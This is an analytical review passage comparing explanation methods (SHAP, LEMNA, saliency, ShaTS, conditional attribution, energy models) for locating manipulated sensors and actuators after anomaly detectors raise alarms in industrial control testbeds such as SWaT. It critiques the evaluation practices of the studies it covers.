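Fung and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, using 43 manipulations from SWaT, 24 from WADI and 89 that they simulated in the Tennessee Eastman process. Each simulated manipulation moved one sensor or actuator by −2, 2, 3 or 5 standard deviations. They ran 100 simulations and dropped 11 because the plant shut down.

Two of their five detectors, a linear autoregressive model and PASAD, treat each channel separately. PASAD measures how far a signal's recent behavior departs from its normal behavior. The other three, a convolutional network, a GRU and an LSTM, each predict the next reading of every channel from the previous 50 time steps.

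The eight attribution methods were occlusion-like replacement, LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and expected gradients (the same calculation as GradientSHAP). LEMNA is similar to LIME but was built for security applications. It fits a mixture of linear models around the input instead of a single one, with a penalty that keeps the weights of neighbouring inputs similar.

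Fung and colleagues use "saliency map" to mean gradient × input, computed for the squared error averaged over all channels. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA can explain only one output at a time, so the researchers applied them to the channel with the largest error. If smearing gives a healthy channel the largest error, these methods explain that channel's error instead of the manipulated channel's, although they can still mark the manipulated channel as an influence on it.

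They first built an artificial test to select the most promising methods. They took a normal window, treated the network's prediction as the true next reading, and shifted one input channel by two standard deviations, so the shifted channel was the only source of error. For the convolutional network on SWaT, that channel's average rank was 2.6 with both saliency and SHAP, 3.8 with LEMNA, and 16.4 when they ranked channels by raw error. Integrated Gradients and expected gradients did worse than plain saliency, possibly because no single reference window represents a plant's normal behaviour.

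For the real test they introduced a score called AvgRank, which divides the manipulated channel's rank by the number of channels and averages the result over all manipulations. Fifth place among SWaT's 51 channels scores about 0.1, and a random order would average about 0.5. The table shows the AvgRank of the raw reconstruction errors (for PASAD, its departure scores) at the moment of detection.

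| Detector | Manipulations detected | Ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| Convolutional | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

The channel with the largest error was the manipulated one in at most 39% of cases. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because operators sometimes changed several channels in one attack and only one channel can rank first. The 67 real manipulations belong to only 47 attacks. The two detectors that treat channels separately did worst. Fung and colleagues suggest that such detectors flag every channel that responds to an attack, because they cannot recognise the response as normal behaviour for a plant in that state.

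An average rank of 0.187 would be ninth or tenth place among 51 channels, but ranking channels by the convolutional network's errors puts the right one in the top five more often than not. A minority of cases with very poor ranks must therefore pull the average up. An operator would find the list quite helpful in some cases and nearly useless in others, and could not tell from the list which kind of case it was.

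The three attribution methods that had done well in the artificial test did worse than the raw errors. For the convolutional network, AvgRank was 0.224 with SHAP, 0.246 with LEMNA and 0.257 with saliency. Raw errors also did better for the GRU and the LSTM.

### When to compute the map

Much of this failure comes from the choice of window. The detector compares its prediction with the latest reading, but the attribution methods score only the 50 steps before it. If the alarm comes at the first manipulated reading, that reading is not in the window, so the methods can mark only normal data. If the alarm comes much later, the window is full of reactions to the attack.

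Fung and colleagues therefore also tried a window that starts exactly when the manipulation does. These are the AvgRank values for the convolutional network, with the number of detected manipulations in brackets.

| Window | Raw error | Saliency | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At detection, within 50 steps (52) | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| At detection, after 50 to 99 steps (10) | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
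| At detection, after 100 steps or more (41) | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |
| At detection, all (103) | 0.187 | 0.257 | 0.224 | 0.246 |
| Starting with the manipulation, detected cases | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.167 | 0.112 |
| Starting with the manipulation, missed cases | 0.334 | 0.180 | 0.172 | 0.106 |

Starting the window when the manipulation began improved LEMNA from 0.246 to 0.112 and also improved saliency and SHAP. Fung and colleagues conclude that attribution methods outperform raw errors with this timing, but their results clearly support this only for LEMNA. On the convolutional network, saliency tied with the raw errors and SHAP was slightly worse. On the other two networks, saliency was slightly worse than the raw errors and SHAP was slightly better.

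Raw errors and LEMNA had their best ranks when detection took 100 steps or more, so late alarms did not harm every ranking. However, the delay groups contain different attacks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of delay. Over 150 steps of the same attacks, raw errors ranked the manipulated sensor well at first and then became less accurate, while the attribution methods started badly and improved.

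The most surprising result, in the last row of the table, is that the attribution methods did about as well on attacks the detector missed as on those it caught. Fung and colleagues see a use for this in later investigations, when an engineer can go back through stored data and try different start times. But the result also suggests a less flattering explanation, that almost any model may give a high score to a channel far from its average, as with the tall spike in the label check. A useful control would rank channels by their distance from their own averages, without using a model. If that ranking did as well as saliency, the saliency map would have added nothing to what the operator could already see on trend charts.

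### Valves, pumps and small changes

The manipulated sensor ranked higher when the manipulation was larger, with every method and detector. This limits the practical value of the attribution maps, since an operator can often see a large change without help.

The type of channel mattered too. These are the convolutional network's AvgRank values when the window begins with the manipulation.

| Method | Sensors | Continuous actuators | On-off actuators |
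|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Saliency | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

The attribution methods were excellent on actuators with a continuous range, such as a valve that can be 40% open, and poor on those that are only on or off. Fung and colleagues think this is because the methods treat an on-off state as a continuous quantity. A pump's on and off are separate states with no meaningful distance between them, unlike temperatures of 20 and 90 degrees.

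Differences between the plants may also explain part of the difference. Most of the continuous actuators are probably control valves in the Tennessee Eastman simulator, where the researchers changed one thing at a time. The on-off valves and pumps are mainly from SWaT and WADI, where some attacks changed several channels together. A fairer comparison would use both kinds of actuator in the same plant.

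Because raw errors and attribution methods had different strengths, Fung and colleagues combined them. They normalised the raw error, the saliency score and the LEMNA score of each channel. For a sensor, the combined score is the plain sum. For an actuator, it is

error + β × (saliency + LEMNA),

with β above 1. Suppose a pump has an error of 0.2 and scores of 0.3 from each attribution method, while a level sensor has 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The plain sums are 0.8 and 1.0, so the sensor ranks higher. With β = 2.5 the pump's score rises to 1.7 and it ranks first.

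The combined ranking beat each individual method at most time steps, whether the researchers counted from the start of the attack or from the alarm. It did best with β = 2.5 and a delay of 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. The researchers chose β using the same attacks on which they scored the ranking, so these results are somewhat optimistic. But the best β was between 1.5 and 3.25 on all three plants, so the gain is unlikely to be due to tuning alone.

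### What seven operators wanted

To find out whether such imperfect lists would be useful, Fung and colleagues surveyed seven people who worked with industrial control systems, from electricity transmission to the ground control of unmanned vehicles. Each saw an example alert from SWaT and rated its usefulness from 1 to 5. The researchers varied how many channels the alert listed and how often the list would omit the manipulated one. The table gives the average rating, with the omission rate in brackets.

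| Channels listed | High error | Medium error | Low error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34 channels in the example, which can never omit the right one, got 2.43.

Operators in the survey by Fung and colleagues seem to have wanted reliable lists more than long ones. Fung and colleagues conclude that operators prefer lists of 10 to 20 channels, but the longer lists in the survey also had lower error rates. At the same error rate, the shorter list usually scored as well or better. With 10% omissions, for example, a list of five scored 4.14 and a list of 20 scored 3.14. One operator preferred at most ten sensors with very few errors, and added that the choice depends on how much work each follow-up test takes.

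The medium column roughly matches the combined ranking's result on SWaT with the LSTM, and the high column matches that of the raw errors. On these ratings, the best available method would be moderately useful with 20 channels and only slightly useful with fewer. Several operators already complained of false alarms that sent them on "wild goose chases", and two thought that organisations would not trust a tool that was often wrong. The sample was tiny and the alerts were hypothetical. Timing operators as they diagnose a staged fault, with and without the list, would test its usefulness more directly.

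### ShaTS against standard SHAP

Franco de la Peña and colleagues tested their whole-device method, ShaTS, on SWaT and compared it with KernelSHAP, whose cell scores they summed by device. For each attack, they averaged each device's share of the attribution over all windows and checked whether the top device was one that the operators had attacked. The detector caught 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. ShaTS ranked an attacked device first in 14 of those, and KernelSHAP in 6. At the level of the plant's six processes, the counts were 19 and 8.

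Some individual attacks are instructive.

| Attack | Attacked | Top device, ShaTS | Top device, KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | P102 | P102 (82.1%) | P102 (11.6%) |
| 4 | MV504 | PIT502 (13.9%) | FIT101 (20.0%) |
| 7 | LIT301 | LIT301 (47.7%) | P206 (8.2%) |
| 17 | MV303 | MV301 (40.7%) | P101 (10.1%) |
| 19 | AIT504 | AIT504 (91.7%) | AIT201 (17.9%) |
| 30 | LIT101, P101, MV201 | P102 (91.6%) | P102 (11.3%) |

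Valve MV504 is not among the recorded channels, so no method could have ranked it first. In attack 17, ShaTS ranked a different valve in the right process first. In attack 30, it gave over 90% of the attribution to pump P102, but the operators had attacked another pump in the same process. A concentrated attribution map is easier to act on than a diffuse one, but attack 30 shows that it can still be wrong.

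ShaTS had the advantage of more sampling in this comparison. It used up to 880 subsets for each of 44 devices, almost 39,000 in total, while KernelSHAP used 3,428 subsets to score 690 cells. Sampling noise would produce the even spread of small scores seen with KernelSHAP, which also did poorly on large windows in the removal tests. Running KernelSHAP on the same 44 groups would show how much of the improvement comes from grouping alone.

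Franco de la Peña and colleagues also trained the detector on labelled attacks, which is unusual. They divided the recording into 1,000-second segments and used most of each segment for training and the end for testing, so an attack that spanned the boundary between the two appeared in both. The network could learn what each such attack looked like, including the state of the attacked device, which would make the root cause easier to recover from an accurate map. An operator facing a new kind of fault would not have a detector trained on examples of it.

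### Replacing a sensor with what it should have read

Thermometer A was easy to find earlier because it read far from its average while B and C did not. Suppose instead that A gets stuck at its average while the burner overheats, so that B and C read 11 degrees above theirs. The closest normal pattern to these deviations, (0, 11, 11), is (6, 2, 2), and the total squared error is 36 + 81 + 81 = 198. With the averages as baseline, A's Shapley value is 0 because its reading equals the baseline, and the two working thermometers get 99 each.

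Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, replace a sensor's readings with values that fit what the other sensors show. For each sensor j, their method finds the K normal windows in which the other sensors look most like the present ones, and computes

φ(j) = (1/K) Σ [f(W) − f(W with sensor j's readings from W′)],

where f is the anomaly score, W the present window and W′ each of those normal windows. In the main experiments K is 3. To make the search faster and less sensitive to noise, the software compares compressed versions of the windows. One variant compresses them with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to summarise and rebuild its input, and the other with UMAP, which keeps similar windows close together.

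In the example, when B and C are 11 degrees above average, A should read 33. Replacing A's 0 with 33 removes the error, so A scores 198. With A at 0 and C at 11, the value of B that best fits normal behavior is 1.1. Replacing B's 11 with 1.1 lowers the error only to about 109, so B scores 89. C also scores 89, so the frozen thermometer, A, now ranks first.

Sensor A scores higher because B and C agree with each other but not with A. If the plant had only A and B, either could be adjusted to fit the other, so both would score the same. A similar problem arises when most of the other sensors have reacted to an attack. Normal windows that resemble their readings may then be hard to find, and the majority may agree with the wrong reading.

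The method is a form of occlusion with a more sensible replacement value. Unlike conditional Shapley values, it gives a score of zero to a channel that the detector ignores, so it still explains the detector.

Mishra and colleagues tested it on 36 SWaT attacks with a detector trained only on normal data. Their main score is the share of attacked channels that appear in the top three, averaged over attacks.

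| Method | Top three | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.138 |
| AERCA (causal) | 0.290 | 0.330 | 0.455 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.513 | 0.601 |
| Conditional, UMAP | 0.481 | 0.523 | 0.638 |
| Conditional, VAE | 0.537 | 0.601 | 0.694 |

Picking three of 51 channels at random would score 0.059, so KernelSHAP did no better than chance. It was also close to chance with four other detectors, while the conditional variants scored between 0.40 and 0.57. ShaTS did much worse here than in its own paper, where it ranked an attacked device first in two thirds of the detected attacks. The detector's exposure to attacks during training may explain much of that difference.

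The averages don't show how sharply results differed between attacks. The VAE variant found every attacked channel in 17 attacks, some of them in 5 and none in 14. The UMAP variant also found none in 14, and in 10 attacks neither variant found any. Those 10 include attack 4, on the unrecorded valve, and attack 19, which seems to be the delayed alarm over the chemical sensor AIT504 described at the start. Results can differ even between attacks on the same sensor. In attack 20, also on AIT504, both variants gave that sensor over 90% of the attribution.

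The lead over ShaTS amounts to about five attacks for the VAE variant and three for the UMAP variant. Mishra and colleagues credit the realistic replacement values, but ShaTS also differs by using Shapley values instead of single replacements. To isolate the effect of conditioning, they compared similar normal windows with randomly chosen ones and showed the result as heatmaps of one example. Scoring both versions on all 36 attacks would provide much stronger evidence.

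They also applied the method to a working blast furnace with over 100 sensors. Process engineers confirmed that the maps identified the correct sensor groups in nearly all the anomalies they evaluated. This is encouraging, but engineers who see the map before deciding on the cause may accept it because it looks plausible. The team also inserted artificial spikes, drifts and dropouts into the recordings, and reports that the method consistently found them. These are easier to find than real faults because nothing in the furnace reacted to them. Fung and colleagues' artificial test was easier for the same reason, and the methods that excelled in it did worse than the raw errors on actual attacks.

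### A model of the plant instead of the detector

*From Graphs to Gradients* (July 2026) does not explain a detector at all. It builds a separate model that assigns every state of the plant an energy, low for normal states and high for abnormal ones. The energy is a sum of terms for single variables and for linked pairs:

E(x) = Σ φi(xi) + Σ φij(xi, xj).

A variable's basic score is the size of the derivative |∂E/∂xi|. For an on-off actuator, it is the difference in energy between the actuator's two states. Other scores measure how a variable affects the energy over many possible states and how strongly its effect depends on its neighbours. Each variable has few links, so the computation grows slowly with the size of the plant.

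The links have no direction, which suits a plant with feedback loops but makes it harder to separate cause from effect. If two channels normally agree and their shared term is (x1 − x2)², its derivatives with respect to x1 and x2 have the same size when the channels disagree, so identifying the wrong channel depends on other terms.

The paper reports that on SWaT, the top-ranked variable rarely matched one labelled as manipulated when the model included few variables, and always did when it included many. The only comparison method was GNNExplainer, which explains graph neural networks and stayed near zero. The area under the precision-recall curve fell as variables were added. Some of that fall is expected, because a random ranking scores lower when manipulated variables are a smaller share of the total. The rise in top-rank precision is harder to explain, but it may depend on which variables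 the smaller models left out.

GNNExplainer is also a weak baseline for this purpose, since it is meant to find what a network's prediction depends on. Raw reconstruction errors, LEMNA or ShaTS would have been more informative comparisons. Like cc-Shapley values, the energy scores may help an operator find a fault, but they would be the same for every detector in the plant.

### Why one correct plot proves little

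Papers on anomaly detectors often end with an attribution plot for one attack, and present a high score on the attacked sensor as confirmation that the explanation works. *From Graphs to Gradients* gives such an example, in which an attacker holds a tank's level reading low, so the controller keeps the inflow pump running and the tank overflows. The paper reports that its explanation agrees with the intuitive chain of cause and effect. But that chain came from outside knowledge of the plant and the incident, and an operator unaware of the attack would have only the scores.

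Even a plot that needs no such help is weak evidence. In Franco de la Peña and colleagues' study, KernelSHAP ranked an attacked device first in 6 of 21 attacks. A paper that included only attack 2 would show the attacked pump, P102, ranked first. Someone who examined five of the 21 attacks at random would find at least one with a correct top-ranked device 85% of the time, and would naturally choose it for the figure.

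Studies in this field have drawn misleading conclusions from small samples. According to Fung and colleagues, an earlier study of SWaT traced eight of ten attacks to the right place using a few of the largest errors, but the data set has 32 usable attacks. Another study drew its conclusions from two attacks. When Fung and colleagues scored all the detected manipulations, the largest error correctly located well under half of them.

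Success on an easy attack is even weaker evidence of reliability, because almost any method that favours unusual readings will mark a sensor far from its average. Once the software can produce a single plot, it would take little extra work to score every attack in the data set, using the raw errors and a ranking by distance from the average as controls.
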